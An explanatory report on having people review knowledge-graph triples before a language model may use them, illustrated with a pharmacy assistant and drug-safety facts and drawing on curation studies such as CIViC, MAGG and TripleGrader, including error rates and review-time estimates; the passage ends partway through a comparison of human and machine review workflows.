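# Human review of knowledge-graph facts as oversight of what a language model may state

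## What it means to approve the facts a language model may state

A knowledge graph stores facts as named relations between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats, or a company and its founder. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can look up facts in such a graph when it writes an answer. If people check the facts beforehand, and the model answers only from the ones they approved, their review is a form of oversight of what the model can state. The reviewers decide in advance which facts the model may use, without reading its answers, and each decision applies to every later question that involves that fact.

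### The parts of a fact

People with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, must not take the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, because it can make the weakness worse. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, give this as an example of a contraindication, a condition that makes a drug dangerous to take. In a knowledge graph the fact looks like this:

(ciprofloxacin, contraindicated in, myasthenia gravis)

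This is a triple. It has a subject, a relation and an object, in that order.

Ciprofloxacin and myasthenia gravis are entities, the things the graph has facts about. Different entities can share a name. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) give the example of Santiago, which could be a city in Chile, Cuba or Spain, or a rock band, and they recommend a unique identifier for each entity. A shared name caused an error in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, where Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026) checked machine-written facts against the public graph Wikidata. A search for Hamlet returned the 1948 film instead of the play, so a correct statement about the play's author failed the check.

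The schema is the set of rules about which kinds of entity each relation may connect. "Contraindicated in" should run from a drug to a medical condition, so a program can flag a triple that has the two reversed. This requires rules for checking data, which Hogan and colleagues distinguish from rules for inferring new data. Software that applies inference rules to a reversed triple will conclude that myasthenia gravis is a drug. Neither kind of rule can establish whether a well-formed triple is true, so (ciprofloxacin, treats, myasthenia gravis) satisfies the schema even though it could hurt someone.

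Provenance is the record of where a fact came from and who approved it, when and why. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, defines it in *PROV-Overview* (2013) as information about the people, things and activities that produced a piece of data, which others can use to judge the data's reliability. For the ciprofloxacin triple, the record might name the drug label, the program that extracted the sentence, and the pharmacist who checked the result against the label.

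A database can also hold a triple that nobody has vouched for. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), the newest version of the web standard for triples, distinguishes triples that are asserted in a graph from those that are only mentioned. For example, a graph can record Bob's claim that Alice's surname is Liddell without asserting that the claim is true. A candidate fact has the second status, because a program or a person has only proposed it. In the approval step, a reviewer accepts, corrects or rejects the candidate, or hands it to someone else. If it passes, it becomes an approved fact, which the model may use.

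### Why a model needs facts from outside

A language model learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text. It produces true and false sentences by the same process and equally smoothly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

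Their explanation starts from an easier task, sorting statements into true ones and plausible errors. Anyone can use a language model for this by counting a statement as true when the model assigns it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

so a model that cannot sort well cannot write accurately either. Spelling follows patterns, and models sort correct spellings from incorrect ones with ease. Birthdays follow no pattern at all. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. Later stages could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to score well end up rewarding guesses. *Artificial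 Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, adds that readers find it harder to spot an error when it arrives inside a fluent and convincing explanation.

Drug safety shows how uneven this memory can be. Rayeed and colleagues looked for known facts about 574 drugs in Wikipedia articles and medical abstracts. The texts included 29% of the conditions the drugs treat and 16% of the conditions that rule them out. Between the smallest and largest of five versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy from memory rose by 18.3 points on what drugs treat but only 5.0 points on who must avoid them. Supplying the official US drug label raised accuracy on the safety questions by 15.8 points when the label contained the answer. Qwen2.5 is a small, older family of models, and current ones would probably recall more, but no model can recall facts that its training text left out.

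Supplying facts at answer time also lets people review them first, which matters more for oversight. What a model learned in training is spread across billions of numbers, and nobody can read through them and remove the false parts. But a triple that goes into the prompt is a line of text, so a pharmacist can check it against the label and delete it if it is wrong, before any customer asks a question.

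### The two conditions

Reviewing the facts controls what the model says only if the approved facts are true and the model keeps to them.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) recounts how a search engine advised users in May 2024 to add glue to pizza sauce. The model was faithfully repeating its source, a joke in a forum thread. Pham and Tran reproduced this failure with triples. They gave models the triples that lead to the known answer to each question, then swapped those triples for copies that lead to a wrong answer. On questions the models could answer correctly without help, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right only 8.2% of the time when given the false triples, and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0%, although the prompt let them use their own knowledge. Llama mostly declined to answer and was wrong about 20% of the time. Qwen followed the false triples more often, and across all the questions with false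 triples it gave 64 more wrong answers than right ones per hundred questions. Approving a false fact can therefore do more damage than leaving a gap in the graph, because the false fact can displace an answer the model would have got right.

Pham and Tran also give a simple way to see what review buys. Let π be the share of questions for which the supplied facts lead to the right answer, and score a system by its right answers minus its wrong ones, per hundred questions. For any system with a fixed habit, such as always following the graph,

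score = π × (score on true facts) + (1 − π) × (score on false facts)

With Qwen, the methods that follow the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 when those facts were true and between −57 and −74 when they were false. If we round these scores to 70 and −70, the same model would score 35 with a graph that is right for 75% of questions and 63 with one that is right for 95%.

The second condition fails when the model answers from memory regardless of what the graph contains. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google part of a knowledge graph that belonged to a different question and a prompt inviting them to combine it with what they already knew. Their answers scored 0.231 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. The graph contributed almost nothing to that score,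 nearly all of which came from questions the models could answer unaided. They scored 0.551 on those questions and 0.006 on the rest. In a pharmacy with a prompt like that, a reviewer who rejects a false triple removes it from the graph but does not change the model's memory, so the model can still state the same falsehood.

A stricter prompt helps. When Canedo told the models to use only the supplied facts and then supplied none, the score dropped to 0.035, compared with 0.299 under a prompt without the restriction, which means the models had mostly stopped answering. Other methods hold a model to a graph more firmly than a prompt does, but they all make the first condition more important. Canedo also found that models do not signal when the triples they receive are wrong, so the more closely a model follows the graph, the less likely it is that a reviewer's mistake will be caught later.

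### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

A reviewer can make a wrong acceptance by approving a false candidate, or a wrong rejection by turning down a true one. The table shows an imaginary reviewer's decisions on ten candidate triples.

| Candidate triple | True? | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes) | Yes | Accept | Correct |
| (metformin, treats, type 1 diabetes) | No | Accept | Wrong acceptance |
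| (metformin, contraindicated in, severe kidney disease) | Yes | Reject | Wrong rejection |
| (ciprofloxacin, contraindicated in, myasthenia gravis) | Yes | Accept | Correct |
| (levothyroxine, treats, hypothyroidism) | Yes | Accept | Correct |
| (levothyroxine, treats, hyperthyroidism) | No | Reject | Correct |
| (propranolol, contraindicated in, asthma) | Yes | Reject | Wrong rejection |
| (isotretinoin, contraindicated in, pregnancy) | Yes | Accept | Correct |
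| (ibuprofen, treats, fever) | Yes | Accept | Correct |
| (amoxicillin, treats, influenza) | No | Reject | Correct |

Precision is the share of accepted facts that are true. The reviewer accepted six triples, of which five are true, so precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Recall is the share of true candidates that end up accepted: five of seven, or 0.71. It takes no account of facts that nobody proposed, so a contraindication that the extraction program missed altogether does not lower it. F1 combines the two measures as their harmonic mean, which is high only when both are:

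F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.77

Someone who approved all ten triples without reading them would have a precision of 0.70, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.82, which is higher than the careful reviewer's F1. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a pharmacy has no reason to weight them equally. It would accept losing a few true statements about what drugs treat in order to keep out the claim that metformin treats type 1 diabetes, a disease in which patients need insulin.

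Wrong rejections can also cause harm. Both wrong rejections in the table removed a safety warning. Hogan and colleagues explain that most knowledge graphs are incomplete by design, so if a graph lists no flight between two cities, there may still be one. Likewise, a missing link between propranolol and asthma does not show that propranolol is safe for people with asthma. If a reviewer wrongly rejects that link, an assistant that treats its absence as evidence of safety will give dangerous advice.

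### How review became the bottleneck

The builders of expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s, such as MYCIN for medical diagnosis and XCON for configuring computers, got their knowledge by questioning human experts, so a person had vouched for the facts from the start. Volunteers later built large public graphs, including Freebase and Wikidata, and the term "knowledge graph" took on its modern sense when Google announced its own in 2012. Researchers also wrote programs to extract triples from text, and language models then made this cheap enough for almost any specialised field. But Bikaun, Stewart and Liu (2024) note in *CleanGraph* that graphs built this way are not guaranteed to be correct, and that fields such as medicine and engineering need experts to verify them. Garrido-Merchán and Puente report that generating about 25,000 facts with GPT-4.1 takes roughly an hour and costs roughly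 $10.50. Checking those facts at half a minute each would take a person more than 200 hours.

### An illustration: the pharmacy assistant

As an invented example, suppose a pharmacy wants an assistant that answers questions about medicines. A language model has read labels, leaflets and reference works and extracted 10,000 candidate triples about 2,000 drugs. Of these, 7,500 are true and 2,500 are false, but nothing marks which are which.

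The error rate is somewhat high for clean sources and plausible for messier ones. *MEDAKA* (2025) describes a graph that a language model extracted from drug leaflets; in a check of 3,549 triples, 0.9% were incorrect and 2.5% partly correct. Garrido-Merchán and Puente found at most two errors in 250 facts from each of two models, but the subjects were well documented, such as Plato and the French Revolution. Other results come closer to a quarter. *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (2026) reports precision just above 0.82 for the weakest model it tested on pharmaceutical documents, measured against a senior pharmacist's annotations. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), two language models judged 8,000 triples extracted from a textbook and rejected 23%, some of which may have been true.

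The highest figure comes from *From Extraction to Governed Memory* (2026), which compares a graph built with checks and expert review to one built without them. Human judges, who did not know which graph a triple came from, found at least partial support for 34 of 40 triples that appeared only in the reviewed graph and 25 of 40 that appeared only in the unreviewed one. The samples are small, and the 37.5% without support in the second group overstates the error rate of the unreviewed graph as a whole, because that group excludes triples that both graphs contain.

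If the pharmacy's errors fell at random across drugs with five triples each, only about 24% of the drugs (0.75⁵) would have no false triples, and roughly 1,500 of the 2,000 would have at least one. Real errors tend to cluster, for instance where the program misread a badly laid-out leaflet, so more drugs would have no false triples and some would have almost all of their triples wrong.

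## Setting up the approval step and judging a fact

The pharmacy has 10,000 candidate triples, about a quarter of them false. To keep the false ones out of the model, it needs a fixed approval process for every candidate and reviewers who know what to look for.

### The route from proposal to log

Two existing systems work in much the same way. CIViC (Clinical Interpretation of Variants in Cancer) is a public database of what published studies report about mutations in cancer. Volunteers called curators submit the records, and trained editors decide which to accept. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* describes MAGG, a system that builds a knowledge graph from documents. Its "domain experts" are language-model agents, and people judged only a sample of the result afterwards.

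A candidate goes through five steps:

1. A person or program proposes the triple together with the passage it came from. MAGG has a separate agent for finding the passage, with instructions to quote the document and not to write a justification of its own. CIViC's submission form has 12 required fields, which Danos, Krysiak and colleagues (2019), in *Standard operating procedure for curation and clinical interpretation of variants in cancer*, describe. They include the gene, the disease and the type of source.
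2. The system assigns the triple to a reviewer. MAGG divides its graph into subject areas with an owner for each, and an entity can belong to several areas. A triple that links a heart drug to a kidney disease could therefore go to two owners.
3. The reviewer decides.
4. The system commits the decision, and only then does the graph change. Proposing and committing are separate commands in MAGG, so a new triple cannot enter the graph without a decision.
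5. The system logs the decision. MAGG stores the owner, the decision and the reason for it. CIViC also requires a comment with every suggested revision, which usually explains why the curator wants the change.

MAGG allows five decisions at the third step, and they differ in what the model may use afterwards.

| Decision | What happens to the candidate | What the model may use |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The reviewer accepts it as written | The triple as proposed |
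| Revise | The reviewer corrects it and accepts the new version | The corrected triple only |
| Reject | The reviewer turns it down, and the log keeps a record | Nothing |
| Escalate | The reviewer passes it to someone else | Nothing, unless that person approves it |
| Approve automatically | A rule accepts it without a reviewer | The triple as proposed |

Escalation is useful only if somebody works through the escalated triples. Otherwise it has the same effect as rejection, and a true warning about a drug can sit in the queue while customers ask about that drug. Automatic approval can instead let a false triple through. The model will use an automatically approved triple exactly as it uses one that a pharmacist has read, so the provenance needs to show which facts nobody has read. CIViC does not allow automatic approval. Its *AI Editorial Policies*, dated December 2025, allow software to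 flag problems and help curators draft text, but a human editor makes every final decision.

The decision also has to reach the program that supplies facts to the model. According to CIViC's *Curating Evidence*, the public can see a new item before any editor has accepted it. The site labels an item yellow until an editor accepts it, then green. Krysiak, Danos and colleagues (2022), in *CIViCdb 2022*, counted 9,127 items in August 2022, of which editors had accepted 4,022, so a program that ignored the labels would have given a model more unaccepted items than accepted ones. In December 2016 editors had accepted 1,678 of 1,703 items. Submissions have since grown much faster than the editors' capacity to review them.

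### What the reviewer has to judge

The reviewer first checks whether the passage supports the triple. In *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* (Reisle, Grisdale and colleagues, 2025), 13 experts compared CIViC claims with evidence from the cited papers and labeled each claim "supported," "refuted," or "not enough information." The experts agreed 77.9% of the time. In 88.1% of the disagreements, one expert had chosen "not enough information" and another had not. They often disagreed about whether the paper had to state a detail or a reader could reasonably infer it.

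A pharmacy would face the same problem. Suppose a reference work warns people with asthma against non-selective beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs. The warning supports (propranolol, contraindicated in, asthma) only if the reader knows that propranolol belongs to that class. The pharmacy should state in its written guidelines whether reviewers may use such knowledge, or two pharmacists will judge the same triple differently.

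The relation needs its own check, because a passage can mention both entities but connect them in a different way. In *TripleGrader*, a tool for grading triples from 0 to 10, Lamichhane and Yue (2026) use the example of a code of ethics that says software engineers "shall maintain integrity and independence" in their judgment. One candidate triple used the relation "have", which turned this duty into a description. In their made-up scores, one grader gives the triple 3 and another gives it 10. A leaflet may also report that researchers studied a drug in a disease, which does not mean that the drug treats it. The reviewer should also check the relation's direction. A schema can catch a reversed triple when one entity is a drug and the other a disease, but it would miss a reversal of (amlodipine, raises blood levels of, simvastatin), because both are drugs.

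An entity can be wrong because it is too broad or too narrow. Reisle and colleagues examined 66 CIViC entries that an automatic checker had flagged and that needed revision. Of these, 29 had the wrong level of detail, such as "breast cancer" where the case report concerned breast ductal carcinoma. Another 16 contained plain mistakes, such as colorectal cancer in place of melanoma. The checker may have been better at finding some faults than others, so these proportions may not hold for the whole database.

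Finally, the reviewer checks whether the triple has lost a condition or a date. *InContext*, a project on the medical context of drug uses, offers a practical checklist. Its annotators read drug labels and marked other treatments given at the same time, the patient's other illnesses, genetic details and timing. CIViC asks its curators to record the disease stage and any earlier treatment, because these can change which clinical guideline applies.

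Dates matter for a similar reason. *CIViC MCP* (Schimmelpfennig, Cody and colleagues, 2026) describes CIViC records about a mutation that makes a lymphoma more likely to respond to tazemetostat, a drug that has since left the market. The records can still describe the trials accurately, but an undated triple such as (tazemetostat, treats, follicular lymphoma) would lead an assistant to recommend a drug that patients can no longer get.

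### A supported triple that misleads

Simvastatin lowers cholesterol and amlodipine lowers blood pressure, so many people need both. Suppose the pharmacy's extraction program reads a table in Drug Safety Update's *simvastatin updated advice on drug interactions*, a notice on the UK government's website, and proposes this triple:

(simvastatin, can be taken with, amlodipine)

The table lists drugs that raise the risk of muscle damage in people who take simvastatin. It marks some of them, including the antibiotic clarithromycin, as contraindicated. Amlodipine is in a different group, with the advice "Do not exceed 20 mg simvastatin daily". Patients can therefore take the two drugs together, so the source supports the triple, and both entities and the relation are correct.

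A customer who takes 40 mg of simvastatin a day asks whether it is safe to start amlodipine. The assistant finds the approved triple and says yes, although the customer's dose is twice the limit.

Rejecting the triple would stop that answer, but the graph would then have no information about the combination, and the 20 mg limit would be missing too. Changing the relation to "contraindicated with" would be false, because the table permits the combination at a low dose. The reviewer should revise the triple so that the limit is part of the fact:

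(simvastatin, maximum daily dose with amlodipine, 20 mg)

This works for one pair of drugs, but it would need a new relation for every drug that interacts with simvastatin. A more general solution is to make the combination an entity in its own right:

(simvastatin with amlodipine, includes, simvastatin)
(simvastatin with amlodipine, includes, amlodipine)
(simvastatin with amlodipine, maximum daily simvastatin dose, 20 mg)

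Reviewers can make this correction only if the schema has such an entity type, so the pharmacy should check its sources for conditions of this kind before review begins. It also has to remove the original triple when the new ones are added, because a search might return only the unconditional version.

A correction can also be too broad. A related UK notice, *simvastatin dose limitations with concomitant amlodipine or diltiazem*, reports no restriction on taking any other marketed statin with amlodipine, so a reviewer who replaced "simvastatin" with "statins" would impose a limit on drugs that do not have one.

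The missing condition can also be a group of patients. (Aspirin, relieves, pain) is true, but it could mislead the parent of a 12-year-old. According to the NHS's *What aspirin is for*, children aged 15 or under should not have aspirin, because in rare cases it causes Reye's syndrome, a serious condition.

### Source support and truth

A reviewer who compares a triple with its passage can confirm that the source supports it, but not that the source is right. The forum joke about putting glue on pizza would pass this check, with an exact quotation as evidence.

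CIViC deals with this by recording claims about studies. Each item links to one publication and shows whether its evidence supports or counts against a conclusion, along with a grade for the type of evidence and a star rating. Curators generally follow the researchers' published conclusions, so an accepted item means that a particular study reported a particular result. A separate kind of record, called an assertion, combines several items to give an overall view of a mutation.

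CIViC also has rules to prevent counting the same finding more than once. Curators should work from the original study, since a review article only repeats what others found. If two publications describe the same patients, curators should avoid recording both or say that they overlap. A pharmacy needs a similar rule for leaflets, because manufacturers of the same generic drug often use nearly identical text, and five leaflets with the same sentence may amount to only one independent source.

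Even a good source can contain a typing error. Reisle and colleagues found a paper that gave a mutation as S80I in one place and S80N everywhere else. The CIViC entry had the correct form, S80N, but a reviewer who saw only the sentence with the error might have changed it to the wrong one. The language model Gemini-2.5 detected the error by working out the amino acid from the DNA code in the paper.

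The pharmacy therefore has to make two judgments. A senior pharmacist can decide which sources to trust before extraction starts, and reviewers can then check each triple against its source. The form should have one reason for rejecting a triple that the source does not support, and another for rejecting a triple because the reviewer knows from experience that the passage is wrong or out of date. The pharmacy then learns whether to fix the extraction program or drop the source.

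The assistant's wording should match the check that reviewers made. If they checked only source support, the assistant can say what the label advises and link to it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues connected GPT-5 to CIViC in this way, with links to the CIViC entry and the publication. They asked GPT-5 what CIViC's evidence showed for 100 combinations of mutation, cancer and treatment. Its accuracy was 0.95 with the connection and 0.30 without it. Because the correct answers came from CIViC, these scores measure how well the model reported the database, and repeating an error in CIViC would have counted as a correct answer.

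### Correcting or deleting

Most faulty candidates are partly right. Lamichhane and Yue took triples that four language models had extracted from two small sets of texts and edited them to match existing human-made benchmarks. Depending on the model and the texts, they kept 10% to 32% of the candidates unchanged, corrected 53% to 71% and deleted 8% to 34%. They also added 11 to 29 triples that each model had missed. Some corrections only brought names into line with the benchmark's conventions, and the editor could see the benchmark, so the figures measure editing work more than error. They still suggest that if reviewers could only accept or reject, they would have to discard many useful facts or admit facts with known faults.

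Deletion is the better choice when a triple is a duplicate, too garbled to repair or useless. In *SSKG Hub* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 12 experts reviewed 73 triples from a standard for company sustainability reports. They removed 24 and kept 49, some with edits. The 33% deletion rate is not an error rate, because many of the deleted triples were near-duplicates or trivial facts.

How the software deletes things also matters. SSKG Hub uses "soft deletion", which marks a triple as removed but lets an expert restore it. When a user deletes an entity in CleanGraph, the editing tool from Bikaun and colleagues, the tool also removes every triple attached to that entity and any other entity left without links. Suppose the extraction program has created a misspelled drug, "amlodipin", with eight correct facts attached. A pharmacist who deletes the misspelled entity also deletes all eight facts.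 Renaming it to "amlodipine" is safer, because CleanGraph then detects that an entity with that name already exists and offers to merge the two.

Correcting a fact means writing a new one, which may also be wrong. A pharmacist who fills in a dose from memory may get it wrong, and the source passage on file may not mention a dose. The reviewer should attach a passage that supports the new wording, and ideally someone else should check the correction. TripleGrader enforces a version of this rule. When the person in charge publishes a revised triple, the software discards the grades for the old wording and prompts the graders to score the new one.

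### What the screen should show

A reviewer who has to search for the source will be slow, or will skip the search and rely on memory. SSKG Hub shows the sentence behind each triple with its document and page number, and opens the original PDF beside it. Reviewers often need the surrounding text. Reisle and colleagues found that 61% of clinically relevant CIViC claims depend on results or tables missing from the paper's abstract. In the simvastatin table, amlodipine shares its dose limit with three other drugs, so a snippet with only the drug's name would omit the limit, which the reviewer most needs.

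Seeing what the graph already contains about the same entities also helps a reviewer. A pharmacist who can see an approved dose limit will notice that a new, unconditional triple conflicts with it. CIViC warns curators about possible duplicates as they fill in the form, according to its founding paper, *CIViC is a community knowledgebase for expert crowdsourcing the clinical interpretation*.

It is harder to decide when a reviewer should see the opinions of other people and programs. In SSKG Hub, a reviewer can ask a language model whether the evidence supports a triple, and the model may suggest a better wording. He and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely too heavily on automated output, and they leave the final decision to the experts. TripleGrader hides the other graders' scores until a grader has entered one. The pharmacy could likewise reveal a language model's verdict only after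 the pharmacist has decided. The pharmacist would then read the passage before seeing the verdict, and any disagreement would be a good reason for a second look.

### Who may approve, and when two people should look

Anyone with an account can submit or comment on CIViC, but only its editors, who numbered 32 in August 2022, can accept submissions. CIViC's *Becoming an Editor* requires candidates to be at least advanced graduate students with publications in a relevant field. They must also have submitted at least ten revisions and ten new items, with five of those items already accepted. At least two existing editors and an administrator then review the application. Editors declare their conflicts of interest every year, and the site disables editing powers for anyone whose declaration is out of date.

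Curators can withdraw their own submissions by rejecting them, but editors cannot approve their own. Krysiak and colleagues point out that at least two people have therefore reviewed every accepted item. According to *Adapting crowdsourced clinical cancer curation in CIViC*, an editor's moderation includes reviewing the literature behind the item.

This safeguard weakens when a program does the extraction. In CIViC, the curator has read the paper before the editor sees the item. In the pharmacy, a language model proposes the triple, so after a single approval only one person has compared it with its source. To match CIViC's protection, the pharmacy would need two pharmacists to check each triple, which would roughly double the work.

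To limit the cost, it can ask for a second reviewer only where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm. Facts about doses, pregnancy and children are obvious candidates, as are triples that the first reviewer has rewritten. *The WoW* (2026), which includes a knowledge graph for education, reserves double review for samples that earlier checks have flagged. At least two experts from the same field judge each sample independently. A panel of three resolves disagreements, and the lead expert decides any major case that remains open. Before reviewing, all 16 experts practised on 100 samples so that they would apply the same criteria.

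Two reviewers can still make the same mistake. Lamichhane and Yue warn that graders may agree because they have misunderstood a guideline in the same way, so they do not let agreement scores decide which triples enter the final set. For example, two pharmacists who have forgotten the simvastatin limit would both approve the unconditional triple.

### Testing an approval step: MAGG

Measuring the effect of an approval step requires building the same graph with and without it. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* reports such a comparison on 100 scientific documents from SciERC, a benchmark in which people had already marked the correct triples. GPT-5 did all the extraction and reviewing. Under strict scoring, a triple counted as correct only if its subject, relation and object all matched the benchmark exactly.

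| Route into the graph | Triples admitted | Strict precision | Strict recall | Strict F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct insertion | 2,881 | 0.066 | 0.271 | 0.106 |
| Insertion after a check against the source | 2,912 | 0.067 | 0.277 | 0.107 |
| One general reviewer | 1,599 | 0.103 | 0.234 | 0.143 |
| MAGG | 1,077 | 0.129 | 0.199 | 0.156 |

MAGG nearly doubled precision but also lost correct triples. Multiplying the number of triples by the precision gives about 190 correct triples with direct insertion and about 139 with MAGG, a 27% drop. The other triples, which did not match the benchmark, fell by 65%, from roughly 2,690 to 940. In a pharmacy, some of the lost correct triples could be safety warnings.

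A precision of 0.129 means that 87% of the admitted triples did not match the benchmark, not that all of those triples were false. The benchmark does not list every fact in the documents and counts a slightly different name for an entity as an error. With looser matching of names and relations, precision was 0.240 for MAGG and 0.119 for direct insertion.

The check against the source made almost no difference, possibly because the agent had instructions to accept reasonable inferences and count partial support as valid. A single general reviewer, which could only approve or reject, achieved most of the improvement in F1. MAGG's reviewers could also revise triples, and they received related facts and earlier decisions from their subject area. With this extra context, they used about 1,309 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per candidate, compared with 123 for the general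 reviewer, when both kinds of reviewer judged the same 2,912 candidates.

Because the benchmark is incomplete, the comparison also included the blinded human check of 120 triples. In that check, 85% of the reviewed graph's triples were at least partly supported, against 62.5% of the other graph's. Two annotators judged each triple, and a third person settled disagreements. The two annotators initially agreed on 75% of triples when judging the relation, 83% for the entities, 85% for source support and 88% for usefulness in answering questions.

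With only 40 triples on each side, the 22.5-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 41 points. All 20 triples that MAGG's reviewers had revised had at least partial support, which fits the case for correcting triples rather than deleting them. However, a sample this small is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

These percentages would overstate how many triples a pharmacy could rely on. The annotators checked the triples only against the source text, not whether they were true. The percentages also include partly supported triples, and a triple that has lost its dose limit could easily be one of them. Even so, the annotators found no support for 5 of the 40 triples that only MAGG had admitted and 3 of another 20 that both routes had admitted. If the pharmacy's approval step performed no better, about one approved fact in eight would have no basis in its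 source.

The last test measured whether the reviewed graph led to better answers. It used 100 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark in which each question requires combining facts from different passages. MAGG's answers exactly matched the expected answer for 51 questions, compared with 38 for an unreviewed graph and 42 for Microsoft's GraphRAG, which also answers questions from a graph. *From Extraction to Governed Memory* credits the 13-question gain over the unreviewed graph to governance, which includes more than the approval step. MAGG also divides its graph into subject areas and sends each question to the relevant ones. The unreviewed graph had no such areas, so some of the gain may come from better organisation rather than from keeping bad triples out. The test was also easier than real use because the graphs came only from passages that helped to answer the questions.

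These experiments all used GPT-5, and the gains may differ with other models. The same model both extracted and reviewed the triples, so a passage it misread during extraction could mislead it again during review. A pharmacist would bring knowledge from outside the model, but would work far more slowly and make different mistakes.

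## How long review takes and how often reviewers are wrong

To check a triple, a pharmacist identifies the drug, finds the passage, reads it and decides whether it supports the fact. The order of the queue affects how long this takes, because the pharmacist has to identify each drug only once if all the facts about it arrive together.

### The cost of checking a fact

Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, timed people as they checked facts about films and actors. The annotators first had to work out which person or film a triple was about. "Michael Jordan", for example, could be the basketball player or a computer scientist. They then looked for evidence, in more than one source where possible. They checked further facts about the same person faster, partly because one web page often covers several.

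The total time follows a simple formula:

time = c₁ × (number of entities) + c₂ × (number of facts)

Here c₁ is the average time to identify an entity and c₂ is the average time to check a fact about it. Only the subject of each triple counts as an entity. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to their timings and got 45 seconds for c₁ and 25 seconds for c₂. In one session, 174 facts about 174 different entities took 3.53 hours. In another, 178 facts about only 24 entities took 1.4 hours. The formula gives 3.4 and 1.5 hours, but a close match is expected because the formula was fitted to data that included these sessions.

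The pharmacy has 10,000 candidate triples about 2,000 drugs. If the queue is sorted by drug, the formula gives

2,000 × 45 + 10,000 × 25 = 340,000 seconds, or about 94 hours

If the triples arrive in random order and the pharmacist has to identify the drug afresh each time, reviewing 10,000 triples at 70 seconds each takes about 194 hours. Sorting the queue saves 100 hours. Having a second reviewer check every triple would bring the sorted total to 189 hours.

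These figures are probably too low for medicines, because a film's release date is easier to check than a contraindication that applies only above a certain dose. The 25 seconds also cover only a yes-or-no judgement, but reviewers will need to rewrite many triples and attach a new passage. Rewriting a quarter of the pharmacy's triples at two minutes each would add 83 hours.

### Measured rates in biomedical curation

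Professional curators usually count articles rather than facts. The Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD) records how chemicals affect genes and diseases. *Text mining and manual curation of chemical-gene-disease networks* reports a test in which three CTD curators worked through the same 112 articles. They averaged about 21 minutes on an article with something to record and two or three minutes on one they rejected. The curators' individual averages were 11, 21 and 31 minutes, so a pharmacy that timed only one of its pharmacists could badly misjudge the total review time. The curators also disagreed about which articles were worth recording: one kept 57 of the 112 and another kept 74.

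Manual curation is possible on a large scale if someone pays for it. *A CTD–Pfizer collaboration* (Davis, Wiegers and colleagues, 2013) describes the manual curation of 88,000 articles for links between drugs and diseases or other observable effects. At the pace of the 112-article test, averaged over all articles, including rejected ones, that would take nearly 20,000 hours.

Extraction software removes only part of this work, because curators do more than enter data. The Immune Epitope Database records which parts of molecules the immune system recognises. *Curation at Scale with EPITOME* reports that one publication took one of the database's curators an average of 0.9 days in 2024. About half of that time went on data entry, 20% on validation and correction, and the rest on reading.

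Language models can also draft entries for curators to review. In *GOFlowLLM*, Green, Ontiveros-Palacios and colleagues (2026) used the language model QwQ-32B to propose entries for the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for what genes do. The model followed the curators' flowchart and quoted evidence for each answer. It processed 6,996 papers in 58 hours and proposed 2,538 entries from 1,785 of them. Curators checked 60 of those papers and judged the proposed term correct in 52.

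A curator still has to review every proposed entry before it can enter the Gene Ontology. If each review took five minutes, reviewing all 2,538 entries would take about 212 hours, nearly four times as long as the model took to produce them. At that pace, the pharmacy's 10,000 triples would take about 833 hours, roughly nine times the estimate from film facts. Pharmacists might be faster, since a drug label is shorter than a research paper and one label can support many triples.

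Review time also depends on how good the output is. Curators at Reactome, a database of the chemical steps inside cells, timed themselves on 19 genes. *Application of Large Language Models for Annotating Genes into Reactome Pathways* reports that a language model's results for 11 of them were good or acceptable and took less than 40 minutes of curator time per gene. For the other eight, the output was too poor or took too long to check.

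### Nine ways to divide the work

Unlike these studies, *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop* (Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues, 2025) compares different divisions of labour between people and machines. It uses the Computer Science Knowledge Graph, which contains 41 million statements that software extracted from 6.7 million papers. A typical statement is the triple (support vector machine, outperforms, decision tree), which relates two methods for classifying data.

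The graph already had two automatic filters. A statistical filter learned from triples that appeared in at least five papers and judged the rarer ones. A schema filter removed triples that connected the wrong kinds of entity. In an earlier version of the study, *Enhancing Scientific Knowledge Graph Generation Pipelines with LLMs and Human-in-the-Loop*, Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues report a precision of 54% and a recall of 95% before filtering. The filters raised precision to 75% and lowered recall to 79%.

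The test set had 3,600 triples in six equal groups. Three groups had passed both filters, two had failed one of them, and the last consisted of triples with a randomly swapped subject or object. Three senior computer scientists judged every triple, and their majority vote became the answer key.

Tsaneva and colleagues then compared nine workflows, from all-human to all-automatic. In the first experiment, they simulated the human reviewer by picking one of the three experts' original judgements at random. In the second, they recruited four advanced doctoral researchers who had not helped build the graph or the answer key. They reviewed a subset of 600 triples and could open the papers behind each one. A reviewer who was unsure could ask a second reviewer, and a third if they still disagreed.

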